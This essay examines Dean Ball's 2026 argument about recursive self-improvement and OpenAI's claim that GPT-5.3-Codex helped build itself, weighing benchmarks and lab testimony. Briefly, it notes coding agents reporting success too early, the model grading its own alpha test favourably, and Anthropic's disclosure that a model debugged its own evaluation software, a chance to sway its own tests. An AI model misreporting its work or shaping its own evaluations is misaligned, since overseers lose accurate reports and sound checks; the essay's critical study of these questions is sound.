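# GPT-5.3-Codex as evidence of automated AI research in Dean Ball's essay on recursive self-improvement

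## What had Dean Ball argued before the model appeared?

In February 2026 Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, published a two-part essay, *On Recursive Self-Improvement*, in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems improve AI systems, and the improved systems then do the next round of improvement. Ball claimed that the companies building the most capable AI had started to hand their research over to it. The first part came out on 5 February. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and said the model had helped create itself. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (Ball, 2026), published a week later, opened with that announcement.

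Ball wrote the essay as a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He had joined in August 2025 from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where he was senior policy adviser for AI and emerging technology. In *Biography*, Ball describes himself as the primary staff drafter of America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy. The foundation's *Dean Ball to join FAI as Senior Fellow* (2025) makes a slightly weaker claim, crediting him with "a key role".

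In the first part of the essay, Ball asks readers to trust what lab staff say. He did not work for an AI company at the time, but in June 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI, first in Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). Ball wrote in *That Untravell'd World* (2026) that he would start on 6 July as head of a new team, Strategic Futures, whose remit includes recursive self-improvement. He would keep a nonresident fellowship at the think tank, and nobody at OpenAI would approve his newsletter in advance. He still held the job in late October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball says he had been thinking about joining a lab for "a few months" when OpenAI approached him, so he may already have been considering it in February.

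### How a lab builds a model

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the two main stages of building a language model. In the first, pretraining, the lab trains the model on vast amounts of internet text. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model works through problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics or programming, and the training strengthens reasoning that leads to correct answers. Each stage is a long computation, called a training run, which staff have to watch and repair.

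Most of a lab's work supports those runs. Researchers think up improvements, write tests to judge the model, build the software to try the improvements at scale, catch bugs during training and merge whatever worked into the main run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists these steps and adds that a failure at any of them can hold up the whole loop. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) sorts the same work by job. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, puzzle over unexpected results and decide which projects get computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, keep it from crashing, fix bugs and assemble datasets. In practice the two jobs overlap.

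A coding agent can do much of the engineering. Such an agent is a language model inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, context and instructions. OpenAI's coding agent is Codex. In *Among the Agents* (2026), published a month before the essay, Ball explained these agents to beginners with a deliberately trivial example, replacing a phrase throughout a file. A chatbot can explain how to do this, while an agent asked in plain English finds the file, writes the command and runs it. Agents can also download files, manage rented cloud machines and call on other AI models, which is roughly what a person needs to do to run a machine-learning experiment.

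Toner and colleagues trace the idea that machines might do this work on themselves to I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, who wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". AI research automation is a broader term for AI doing any amount of the work that a lab's researchers and engineers would otherwise do, even if an agent only fixes a bug for an engineer. Recursive self-improvement also requires the loop. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from later in 2026, defines it more strictly as an AI being able to design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and the company says "We are not there yet". Ball put recursive self-improvement in his title but wrote mostly about automated AI research.

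### The four premises

Ball (2026), in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, begins with a flat statement that America's major frontier labs "have begun automating large fractions" of their research and engineering. (In the copy of Ball's essay on his think tank's website the verb is "will have begun", which makes it a forecast.) A few paragraphs later he asks for something weaker. Readers need only assume, with him, that substantial automation is a near-term possibility. He declines to argue the point at length, because he thinks events have settled the old debates about what AI can do. He does list what a person would have to believe:

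1. AI research consists largely of work like optimising complex software, designing and testing experiments for training, and building the interfaces through which people use a model.
2. A great deal of this work comes down to software engineering.
3. AI models are not geniuses yet, but they are reaching high levels of human competence.
4. Lab leaders and staff are serious when they call research automation a near-term goal, and research staff are telling the truth when they say that AI already writes a large fraction of their code.

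The two premises about the nature of the work are plausible for engineers but less so for scientists. Ball's examples are mostly engineering, except for experimental design. Toner and colleagues, reporting on a July 2025 workshop of lab staff, academics and forecasters, found little data on what AI research consists of. They cite one small study that divides it into six activities: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing them, communicating, and reading other people's work. They count only running and analysing experiments as mainly engineering.

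Ball had some first-hand evidence of the models' competence. In the month before *Among the Agents*, he used coding agents to replicate three machine-learning papers and run hundreds of experiments with language models. He concluded that the agents met some definitions of artificial general intelligence, but also found them overconfident and inclined to report success too early. This is one enthusiast's experience, though anyone with a subscription could repeat it.

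Outsiders have no comparable way to test the premise about honesty. It combines two claims, that the labs mean what they say about the future and that their researchers describe the present accurately. Both could be true even if research has not become much faster. If the slow part of an experiment is waiting for chips or interpreting the result, AI could write nearly all the code and save little time. Toner and colleagues mention a study in which AI tools slowed some software developers down.

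Ball had little choice but to rely on the labs' own accounts. He expected the automation to happen "almost entirely behind closed doors", and Toner and colleagues judged that public knowledge of it depended almost wholly on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. They added that private conversations, at the workshop and elsewhere, confirmed heavy use of AI inside the labs, but some of those conversations were with lab employees. So Ball had already asked his readers to accept this sort of evidence before OpenAI made its announcement about GPT-5.3-Codex. Readers who accept his fourth premise will take the announcement as confirmation, but it gives those who doubt the premise no separate reason to change their minds.

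### A lab with 1,000 researchers

To explore what automation might do, Ball imagines a lab with 1,000 research and engineering staff. Of these, 800 look for gains within the current way of building models, and 200 look for new paradigms. Both groups design, run, analyse and write up experiments, and much of that work is writing code.

The 800 researchers are looking for what Amodei calls compute multipliers. With a multiplier of 2, a lab can spend $5 million to get a score on a coding task that used to cost $10 million. According to Amodei, labs regularly find small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes one of about 2, and once in a while one of about 10. Ball cites Amodei as saying that labs with human researchers become 400% more efficient in a year. That figure probably comes from Amodei's January 2025 essay, where he writes "I'd guess the number today is maybe ~4x/year". Judging by the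 context, his estimate may include gains from better hardware, which the 800 researchers would not be responsible for.

Ball also makes a mistake with units. He uses 400% to mean four times, but a fourfold gain is strictly an increase of 300%. His percentages work only as multipliers, which is how they are used in the table. The last column applies each multiplier to a model that costs $100 million to train today.

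| What automation does to the yearly gain | Ball's figure | As a multiplier | Cost of an equally good model a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (human researchers only) | 400% | 4 | $25 million |
| Raises it by a fifth | 480% | 4.8 | about $21 million |
| Doubles it | 800% | 8 | $12.5 million |
| Raises it tenfold, in line with ten times the researchers | 4,000% | 40 | $2.5 million |

Ball thinks the tenfold case is unlikely. Human researchers may have already found most of the worthwhile gains, in which case 480% or 800% is a better estimate. In his most pessimistic version, there are no additional gains to find, and the automated researchers just reach the same ones sooner.

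Ball doesn't present his illustration as a forecast, and the range from 480% to 4,000% is too wide to be much use as one. The percentages also don't measure how much faster research would go, because efficiency gains multiply. If one year of research makes computing power go four times as far, doing two years of research in one makes it go sixteen times as far, whereas Ball's doubling gives eight. Research at ten times the speed would produce a multiplier of about a million in a single year, which seems a good reason to doubt that gains could keep pace with the number of researchers for long.

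Ball is less definite about the 200 looking for new paradigms. Automation would let them test ideas far more quickly, but how much this matters depends on how good the ideas are and how many directions remain. Some may need new data from the physical world. Robots that can do all manual labour, for example, might require recordings of human perception that no automated researcher can collect from inside a data centre. Still, he would find it strange if automation brought no meaningful gains here.

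### What Ball concedes

Ball admits that the models of early 2026 had reliability and quality problems when carrying out an experiment over several days, and that they "often fall down altogether" when asked to come up with interesting hypotheses and research agendas. Later that year, Anthropic similarly reported that its Claude models could match or beat skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but still had large gaps in the judgement needed to choose goals.

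Ball replies that the models may not need great ideas, since a brilliant human researcher with an army of automated juniors could try out countless variations on one insight. This is a decent answer to the worry about hypotheses, but it makes his other concession more awkward. Experiments need computing power, and if that stays scarce, somebody has to decide who gets it. Ball describes that process as bureaucratic and ultimately political, and much harder to automate than coding. The automated juniors would increase the demand for chips. The same shortage would limit the 800 searching for efficiency gains, but Ball doesn't account for it in his arithmetic about them.

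He also reports the sceptics' point about diminishing returns. As a rule of thumb, ten times the computing power might take a model from 90% reliability to 99%, and the next tenfold increase only to 99.9%. Ball leaves open whether automation will overcome this. Progress might speed up within the familiar paradigm, so that most of the public hardly notices, or the technology might change in kind. He compares the first case to a car going from 200 to 300 miles an hour, and the second to a car that starts to fly.

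Ball also expected the labs to bring enormous new data centres into use during 2026, at the same time as the automated researchers, and he thought the data centres alone might produce a jump in capabilities. This makes his claims about automation harder to check, because fast progress in 2026 could come from the data centres instead.

### The forecast

Ball predicts that within a year or two, each frontier lab's effective workforce will grow from single-digit thousands to tens and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI agents.

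In support, Ball says that OpenAI envisions hundreds of thousands of automated research "interns" within about nine months. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, reproduces the post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set the goal of having "an automated AI research intern" by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of GPU chips. Altman's figure was for the chips, and he gave no count of interns, though one could perhaps read the post as implying many copies working in parallel. He also said that OpenAI might "totally fail" at the goal. Ball offers no other source for his figure.

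OpenAI declared in September 2026 that it had met the goal. It reported that in mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had worked less in total than humans. Counted purely in hours, agents had roughly quadrupled the labour going into research about six months after Ball wrote. The growth he predicted, from thousands of workers to hundreds of thousands, would take something like a hundredfold increase. An agent's hour could also be worth much more or less than a researcher's, depending on the task. The change was in the direction Ball predicted, and the one or two years he had allowed had not yet passed.

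## What did OpenAI say the model did in its own making?

*Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (OpenAI, 2026) says near the top that GPT-5.3-Codex was OpenAI's first model "instrumental in creating itself", which is the claim Ball took up. According to OpenAI, the Codex team used early versions to debug the model's training, diagnose test results and manage deployment, which means getting a model to users and keeping it running. A later section of six paragraphs gives examples. Most of the document is an ordinary product announcement, with demonstration games, benchmark scores and a section on cybersecurity.

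A model can help make itself because a lab can use it before training ends. Training changes a model gradually, so staff can save a copy at any point, put it in a harness and give it work. If the copy finds a bug in the training software, engineers can fix it, which improves the finished model. A lab can also train one version, use it to improve the training recipe and then train another. OpenAI says that staff used earlier versions "to improve training and support the deployment of later versions", which could describe either method. It doesn't say how many versions there were or how early they came. No version can work on training it has already been through, so "itself" means later versions with the same name.

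OpenAI also traces the recent improvements in Codex to research projects "spanning months or years" across the company. A good deal of the work behind GPT-5.3-Codex therefore predates any version of the model.

### The training run

OpenAI says that its research team used Codex to monitor and debug the training run, which is its first example. A run can keep many chips busy for weeks, and in that time chips can fail, some of the data can turn out to be corrupt, or the model's scores can drop for no obvious reason. Somebody has to notice the problem, work out the cause and decide whether to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. OpenAI doesn't describe any problem that Codex caught. Its description would fit an agent that reads logs all night and alerts an engineer, but it would also fit one that rewrites the training code on its own, which would be far more impressive.

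Codex also helped to track patterns during training, when a model may start to write longer answers, for instance, or give up on hard tasks sooner. OpenAI says that Codex provided "a deep analysis on interaction quality", presumably meaning how well the model worked with people, and proposed fixes. The word "proposed" suggests that researchers decided which fixes to adopt. Codex then built applications that researchers used to judge how the new model's behaviour differed from that of earlier models.

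OpenAI's *From hypothesis to dashboard in an hour* (2026), published a month before the release, describes a similar job in more detail. Aidan McLaughlin, a researcher on OpenAI's core models team, wanted to examine a large training dataset and asked Codex to build a website to visualise it. About an hour later he had a dashboard with summaries of each class of data and the individual records underneath. The dashboard made a faint signal in the data obvious, so the team moved from asking whether the signal existed to asking how to train on it, which led to new training techniques.

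OpenAI says the dashboard would normally have taken weeks. That may be right, but McLaughlin was less familiar with this kind of programming and used to put it off, so he might not have built a dashboard without Codex. In that case, Codex gave him a tool he would not otherwise have had, but saved him no time. Counts of the hours that AI saves have this problem in general.

Some researchers also let Codex make decisions. Karel D'Oosterlinck of OpenAI, whom the blogger Simon Willison (2026) quoted the day after the release, uses it to prepare experiments in unfamiliar parts of the company's code. Codex searches the staff's Slack channels for relevant discussions, collects useful changes from colleagues' experimental code and writes notes with links to everything it found. It then sets up the experiment and chooses many of the hyperparameters, the settings that researchers fix before training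 starts. D'Oosterlinck describes these as decisions "I couldn't possibly make without much more effort". OpenAI's announcement contains nothing this specific about training, but D'Oosterlinck was talking about one-off experiments, where a bad choice does much less harm than it would in the main training run.

### The harness and the launch

Engineers also used Codex to adapt the harness to the new model. According to Gabriel Chua, an OpenAI engineer whose explanation Willison (2026) reposted, OpenAI trains its Codex models with the harness in place and shapes the harness around how the models plan, use tools and recover from failure. A new model can therefore need a modified harness to work at its best. OpenAI doesn't list the modifications, but it mentions two kinds of fault that Codex helped track down after users ran into "strange edge cases".

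Both involve how the harness feeds text to the model, which Bolin (2026), of OpenAI, describes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness first sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. If the model replies with a command, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends everything back. This repeats until the model answers the user, which ends the turn. A single turn can involve hundreds of commands.

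OpenAI calls the first kind of fault "context rendering bugs". It doesn't explain the phrase, which probably refers to mistakes in assembling the prompt that leave the model with garbled or incomplete text.

The other was a low cache hit rate. The harness resends the whole conversation after each command, so the total amount of text it sends grows quickly. If each command adds one page, the harness sends 1 + 2 + ... + 100 = 5,050 pages over 100 commands, of which only 100 are new. Prompt caching avoids most of this waste by storing the computation for the old pages, so the model has to process only the new one. This works only if the new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the old prompt. Bolin describes an earlier bug that caused cache misses because Codex listed its tools in an inconsistent order.

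Finding a fault like that takes careful investigation, and if Codex did it without much guidance, it did work that would otherwise go to a skilled engineer. But a better hit rate makes a model cheaper and faster to run without making it more capable.

OpenAI also says that at launch, GPT-5.3-Codex was "dynamically scaling GPU clusters to adjust to traffic surges". When more people use a model, the company needs more chips to run it, or replies slow down. OpenAI doesn't explain whether the model decided how many chips to add or helped staff decide. Either way, this was operations work on a model that had already been released, so it is weak evidence that the model helped create itself.

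### The alpha test

OpenAI's fullest example comes from alpha testing, the stage when a company tries out a product before releasing it. A researcher wanted to know how much additional work GPT-5.3-Codex was getting done per turn, and how this affected productivity. The study went like this:

1. The researcher put the question to the model.
2. The model chose things to estimate from the records of test sessions: how often the agent asked for clarification, how often users responded positively or negatively, and how much progress the agent made on the task.
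3. It wrote several simple "regex classifiers" to estimate them. A regex, or regular expression, is a pattern that a program looks for in text. A classifier for unhappy users might count messages containing "that's wrong" or "undo", for example, though OpenAI hasn't published the actual patterns.
4. It ran the classifiers over all the session logs.
5. It wrote a report, which concluded that people were happier with the new model. The agent understood their intent better, made more progress per turn and asked fewer clarifying questions.

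Here the model designed the study, ran it, analysed the results and communicated them, which are four of the six research activities that Toner and colleagues list. The researcher supplied the question. The model therefore did most of the research project, and the project was useful because a team needs to know whether its changes to a model worked.

The project was also small and fairly easy, and a competent analyst could probably have written the classifiers in an afternoon. They are crude because a pattern that treats "great" as praise will also count "great, now it's broken". OpenAI doesn't report how many sessions there were, how large the differences were, or whether anyone read a sample of the logs to check the classifiers.

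Another difficulty is that progress per turn may not reflect productivity, which the researcher had asked about. A turn lasts until the agent stops issuing commands, so an agent can get more done per turn just by working longer before it stops, without getting more done per hour. The model was also assessing itself, and its assessment was favourable. The counting left little room for bias, but the model had chosen which patterns to count.

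OpenAI says alpha testing also produced "unusual and counter-intuitive results" because GPT-5.3-Codex was so different from its predecessor. A data scientist worked with the model to build new data pipelines (software that collects and prepares data for analysis) and to make richer charts than the team's standard tools allowed. Codex then summarised the main findings from thousands of data points in under three minutes. The data scientist seems to have stayed closely involved, since OpenAI says the two "co-analyzed" the results. OpenAI doesn't say what was counter-intuitive about the results or how long a person would have needed to write the summary.

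### Which model was running?

OpenAI sometimes credits GPT-5.3-Codex with the work and sometimes just "Codex".

| Work | Stage | Name OpenAI uses |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and debugging the training run | Training | Codex |
| Tracking patterns, analysing interactions, proposing fixes, building applications | Training | Codex |
| Adapting the harness | Not stated | Codex |
| Finding context-rendering bugs and the cause of low cache hit rates | After people had started using the model | Codex |
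| Measuring work per turn | Alpha testing | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Building data pipelines and charts | Alpha testing | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Summarising the alpha-test data | Alpha testing | Codex |
| Scaling GPU clusters | Launch | GPT-5.3-Codex |

Chua defines Codex as a model plus a harness plus "surfaces", the apps and other interfaces through which people use it, so "Codex" and "GPT-5.3-Codex" are not interchangeable names. OpenAI regularly replaces the model. In November, Willison (2025) noted that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had become the default. GPT-5.2-Codex came out in mid-December, according to heise's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, a German news report on the new release.

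In every example where OpenAI names GPT-5.3-Codex, the model was already being tested or released. In its examples from the training run, where a contribution would matter most to the claim, OpenAI names only "Codex". OpenAI also says that early versions helped to debug training, and there is no particular reason to doubt it. But unless OpenAI had already trained an early version separately, none existed when the run began, so any help at that point must have come from a predecessor.

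Some of the help that OpenAI describes probably came from GPT-5.2-Codex or older models, though nobody outside the company can tell how much. In a summary of a December 2025 event, OpenAI said that nearly all of its engineers used Codex. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex group, told Fast Company Middle East that the product got a major boost that month from GPT-5.2, which was more reliable when working on its own. Engineers are unlikely to have stopped using these tools while they built the next model.

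Ball reproduces two paragraphs at the start of Part II. They include the training examples but not the alpha-test study, in which OpenAI names the model and explains what it did.

### The benchmark scores

If GPT-5.3-Codex helped more than its predecessor, it should be better at this sort of work. OpenAI published both models' scores on several benchmarks, including these three tests of coding and computer use.

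| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (public set) | Fix bugs and add features in real software projects | 56.4% | 56.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Complete whole jobs from a command line | 64.0% | 77.3% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Carry out tasks on a desktop computer by looking at the screen | 38.2% | 64.7% |

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) collects problems that might take a professional hours or days. The agent gets a project's code and a description of what needs to change, and its solution has to pass a set of tests. The reference solutions average 107 lines of code across about four files. OpenAI calls the model's score "a new industry high", but the gain of 0.4 points is only about three of the 731 problems in the public set, and could easily disappear if the test were run again. OpenAI also says the model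 used fewer tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write, than any earlier model, so it may have solved about as many problems for less money.

The improvement on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is much more convincing. *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) presents it as a harder and better-checked version of the original benchmark. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes its 89 tasks, which include compiling code, training models, configuring systems and debugging. A program checks whether the agent has succeeded. The gain of 13.3 points equals about 12 tasks. Of the three benchmarks, this one is closest to the work OpenAI says Codex did on the training run, although only some of its tasks involve machine learning.

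OSWorld-Verified shows the largest gain, but it has the least to do with building models. Its tasks include editing documents, spreadsheets and images. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) explains how the lab dealt with some 300 reported problems in the original benchmark, such as ambiguous instructions and websites that had changed. It puts human performance at about 72%, so GPT-5.3-Codex raised the score from roughly half the human level to nine-tenths of it. The tasks are fairly short. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes a successor whose tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours.

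GPT-5.3-Codex and the general-purpose GPT-5.2 both scored 70.9% on GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work in 44 occupations. None of these benchmarks measures AI research directly. The system card, the safety report that accompanied GPT-5.3-Codex, includes OpenAI's tests that come closer to doing so.

### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI sums up its examples as a "powerful acceleration of our research, engineering, and product teams", and reports that many staff say their jobs have changed fundamentally. In a post about the release, Altman expressed amazement at how much sooner OpenAI could "ship" the model by using it, and said he expected this to continue. Neither he nor the company quantified the acceleration. The announcement's "25% faster" refers to how fast the model runs for users, not how fast OpenAI built it.

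Altman's word "ship" also covers more than research. A company can ship a model sooner because it fixed the harness quickly or prepared the launch well, even if the training took just as long. GPT-5.2-Codex appeared about a month after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and GPT-5.3-Codex just under two months after that, so the gap between releases grew. This doesn't support Altman's claim, but it isn't good evidence against it either, because a bigger improvement may take longer to build.

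OpenAI doesn't estimate how many hours Codex saved or what share of the work it did. It also reports no failures, although any engineer who used an agent for weeks would have seen some, such as bugs it missed, fixes that made things worse or analyses that someone had to redo. OpenAI was advertising a coding agent and had a reason to pick its best examples. Without a record of the failures, readers can't tell how much checking the staff had to do, and checking could use up much of the time saved.

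OpenAI also does not compare the project with development without AI. A full comparison would mean building the model twice, which no company would do. But OpenAI could have run a smaller one, for example by randomly assigning similar bugs to engineers with and without Codex and timing the fixes.

OpenAI's staff do sometimes publish estimates. Six days after GPT-5.3-Codex's release, *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) described a software product for which Codex had written every line of code. The team estimated that writing the code by hand would have taken about ten times as long. This was the team's own guess about a different kind of project, but it is specific enough for sceptics to dispute.

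In September 2026, OpenAI released some measurements of its research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that one of them, experiments per active experimenter, goes back to January 2025. If OpenAI was already collecting this figure at the time, it could have included a year of data in the February announcement.

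## How does Part II use OpenAI's statements?

Part II came out on 12 February, a week after OpenAI's announcement. Ball begins with one sentence saying that OpenAI had released a model "that the company claims helped to engineer itself". He then quotes two paragraphs of the announcement.

These paragraphs contain the examples from the training run. They also mention that early versions helped with later ones, and that many employees described their jobs as fundamentally different from what they were two months before.

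In his two-sentence comment on all this, Ball calls these "the early stages" and expects the scale of automation to grow considerably within a year. Evidence so far supports the forecast. In September, after OpenAI published data on how its researchers work, Willison wrote that 2026 had been the year when this way of working took off at the company. But growth later in the year doesn't show how much automation there was in February.

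### From "claims" to "demonstrated"

Ball's next paragraph begins by saying that automated AI research is "already happening to some extent (as OpenAI has demonstrated)". A few lines earlier, at the top of the page, he had presented this as OpenAI's claim. The change matters because demonstrating something, unlike claiming it, means giving other people a way to see that it is true.

Nothing between the two phrases justifies the stronger verb. Ball's own two sentences are a description and a forecast, so they contain no evidence. OpenAI's paragraphs only restate the claim in more detail. The detail makes the claim somewhat more credible, since a detailed story is riskier to invent than a vague one, but it includes no bug, log or measurement that readers could examine.

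There are kinder readings of Ball's word "demonstrated". He may have picked it up from OpenAI, which says in the passage he copies that early versions of the model "demonstrated exceptional capabilities". But OpenAI was describing what its own staff saw, which Ball's readers did not see. He may also have used the word loosely, to mean "illustrated".

The best reading, I would guess most philosophers would say, is that Ball attaches the two verbs to different propositions.

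Someone could reasonably accept that AI does some of the work at an AI lab but doubt that a model helped to engineer itself, which is a much more surprising claim.

Ball also calls the existence of automation "the upshot of last week's analysis". But in Part I he only asked readers to assume that automation was coming soon, so the analysis that followed can't establish it. Part I does make some claims about the present, such as that current models already seem to automate large portions of the work, but they rest on the same kind of testimony from lab staff. Even the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a sympathetic reader, describes most of the essay in *AI #157* as metaphors and intuition pumps about what is going to happen.

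Like Ball's essay, *Monday AI Radar #12* restates the labs' claims more firmly than the labs made them. The newsletter, which made Ball's essay its top pick, says employees at OpenAI and Anthropic have "confirmed" that their models are significantly accelerating their own development. Employees' reports can hardly confirm their own companies' claims. The newsletter also sums up the situation with "The intelligence explosion has begun", whereas Ball treats an intelligence explosion as the extreme end of what might happen.

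### The argument step by step

Ball doesn't set his argument out formally. It seems to go like this, with the support for each step in brackets:

1. OpenAI says that its staff used Codex, including early versions of the new model, for research and engineering on that model. (The quotation proves this, because it only concerns what OpenAI said.)
2. What OpenAI says is accurate. (This rests on trust in the labs, which is one of Part I's premises.)
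3. Debugging a training run and building research tools are part of AI research and engineering, so some automation already exists. (The quotation supports this if OpenAI's account is accurate. Part I supplies the view of what the work consists of.)
4. Automation will expand considerably within a year. (This is a forecast. The remark about jobs changing in two months gives it a little support, and the rest comes from Part I.)
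5. The effect on AI progress will fall somewhere between a marked acceleration and an intelligence explosion, and nobody knows where. (This is Ball's judgement, building on Part I.)
6. Even the mildest of these outcomes would matter a great deal, because AI already affects geopolitics, the economy and national security. (Judgement again.)
7. Policymakers therefore have good reason to act now, and independent experts should check what the labs say. (Judgement, which Ball defends in the rest of Part II.)

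Ball could have cut OpenAI's paragraphs and kept his conclusion, because they bear almost entirely on the present and most of his argument is about the future. He promised a "targeted policy measure" at the end of Part I, so he had presumably settled on the policy before he could use the announcement. His argument also requires only a serious chance of automation in the near future. The announcement was a convenient illustration, which may be why he didn't examine it very closely.

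The riskiest inference is from some automation to a great deal of it with large effects. An agent that reads training logs saves engineers some work, but it doesn't follow that a hundred thousand such agents would all find useful work. Ball argues this point in Part I, and OpenAI's paragraphs don't strengthen his case.

Mowshowitz accepts Ball's account of the facts almost entirely but rejects his conclusion. He thinks Ball's proposals are good but fall far short of what the problem requires.

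### The bearish case

At the bearish end of Ball's range, automation speeds up AI progress about as much as reasoning models did. Labs train these models to work through a problem at length before answering. According to Ball, new models came out every six to nine months before the switch to reasoning and every three to four months after it. With automated research, noticeably better models might arrive every one to two months.

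Ball acknowledges that this is an odd thing to call bearish by adding "yes, bearish" in brackets. It is more optimistic than some of the outcomes he had considered a week earlier. Part I includes a case in which automation raises the yearly gain in efficiency by only a fifth, and another in which it doubles the gain. These cases can be converted into gaps between models if each new model needs the same efficiency gain over the last one as it does today, and nothing else changes. If efficiency multiplies by 4 in a year, a gap of three months gives a gain of about 1.41 (the fourth root of 4). If it multiplies by 8, the same gain takes only two months. With a yearly multiplier of *m*, the gap shrinks to log 4 / log *m* of its present length.

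| Case in Part I | Yearly multiplier | Gap between models |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers only | 4 | 3 to 4 months |
| Automation raises the gain by a fifth | 4.8 | 2.7 to 3.5 months |
| Automation doubles the gain | 8 | 2 to 2.7 months |
| Automation raises the gain tenfold | 40 | 1.1 to 1.5 months |

On these assumptions, even doubling the gain barely gets a lab to one new model every two months. Ball's bearish case lies mostly between the doubling and the tenfold case, which he had called unlikely. The calculation is crude, since new research paradigms and the data centres Ball expected in 2026 could also shorten the gap.

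The level of this floor matters because Ball says the policy implications are significant "even in the most bearish scenario". If automation only shortened the gap from 3 months to 2.7, hardly anybody would notice, and the case for acting would be weaker. Ball could reply that policymakers should prepare for the worse outcomes even if a mild one is possible. That is reasonable, but it relies on the chance of a dramatic outcome, not on the mildest one being important.

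The pace of releases is also hard to use as a test. In *Recursive self-improvement from AI models* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), the economist Tyler Cowen points out that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex less than two months after its previous Codex release, on 18 December. The gap was 49 days, so judged by dates alone, Codex had reached Ball's bearish pace before he described it. Ball might answer that he meant noticeably better models, and that one quick release isn't a trend. But he also says that labs may raise their version numbers less often for marketing reasons. Counting releases could therefore make progress look either faster or slower than it was.

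Cowen expects faster improvement than Ball's bearish case. He imagines updates arriving monthly by the latter part of a year, and overall improvement perhaps five to ten times faster once AI does most of the programming. But he also lists things that would slow it down. People still have to guide the models, lawyers may have to approve a release, someone has to write a marketing plan, and safety testing, energy and chips take time or money. Most of these would delay a new model no matter how quickly Codex fixed the bugs in its training.

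### The bullish case

In the bullish scenario, automated researchers suddenly solve problems that now call for new paradigms. Ball's example is continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from experience after training. Models also become much more reliable on long tasks and appear in many new forms. The result could credibly be called superintelligence, and it arrives "within a few months to at most a couple of years" after automated research begins in earnest.

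The last two words determine when the period begins. Ball doesn't date the bullish case in Part II, but at the end of Part I he writes that the automation of AI research will begin in earnest "this year". If the bullish case is right, the two statements together imply that superintelligence will arrive between the middle of 2026 and the end of 2028.

A commenter from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warned readers under Ball's essay not to take "in earnest" to mean "now". The group expects an intelligence explosion at roughly the point when AI can do all of the research. The commenter thought this was probably still some years away, though it could conceivably happen in 2026, and that AI at the time was speeding up research by less than 50% overall. If Ball's couple of years begin only at full automation, they could end well into the 2030s. OpenAI's paragraphs describe people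 using an agent for parts of their work, so by the commenter's definition that period had not yet begun.

Ball could have used evidence of his own here. In a post quoted in Mowshowitz's review of the model, *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, Ball says that GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 changed his mind about continual learning, which now looked more tractable to him. This is only an impression, but it is first-hand and bears on the bullish case more directly than anything OpenAI says about training runs.

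Ball considers both more frequent releases and superintelligence real possibilities, but thinks something in between is most likely. He gives no probabilities, and "in between" includes a very wide range of outcomes.

### How good a witness is OpenAI?

OpenAI was in a position to know what Codex did because its staff ran the training and watched Codex work, which nobody outside the company could do. Many employees would also have known if the examples were false, so OpenAI is unlikely to have invented them outright.

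OpenAI was also selling a product. Fortune (2026) describes the release as part of a race to build the most powerful coding model, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day. The idea of self-improvement had marketing value too. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, several companies later took advantage of the sudden prominence of the term "recursive self-improvement", and OpenAI wrote that it saw "early signs" of such improvement in its systems.

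Outsiders can more easily check some of OpenAI's other statements from that month, and those don't inspire much confidence. Mowshowitz complains that the company tried to win the contest between coding agents by announcing that it was already winning. For example, Altman shared a post saying that nearly all the best engineers were switching from Claude to Codex, and said he was pleasantly surprised that it was happening so quickly. Mowshowitz found that the replies to the post didn't support it, and that most people he heard from considered Codex competitive but not the best. If OpenAI exaggerated Codex's popularity, it may well have also exaggerated how much Codex helps its own staff.

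Most of the people OpenAI was addressing were customers, who would take a model's work on its own training as a recommendation, so the statement was not clearly an admission against OpenAI's interest. People worried about AI safety do find such work alarming, and Mowshowitz quotes one reader of the announcement who asked, "Why are they confessing?!"

Anthropic made a similar disclosure that looks more like a confession. It said that it had used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software for evaluating that same model, because time was short. It described this as a potential risk, since a misaligned model could influence the tests of its own capabilities. This disclosure makes OpenAI's account more believable, because if one lab was using an unreleased model to repair its own testing software, a rival could plausibly have been doing much the same with a training run.

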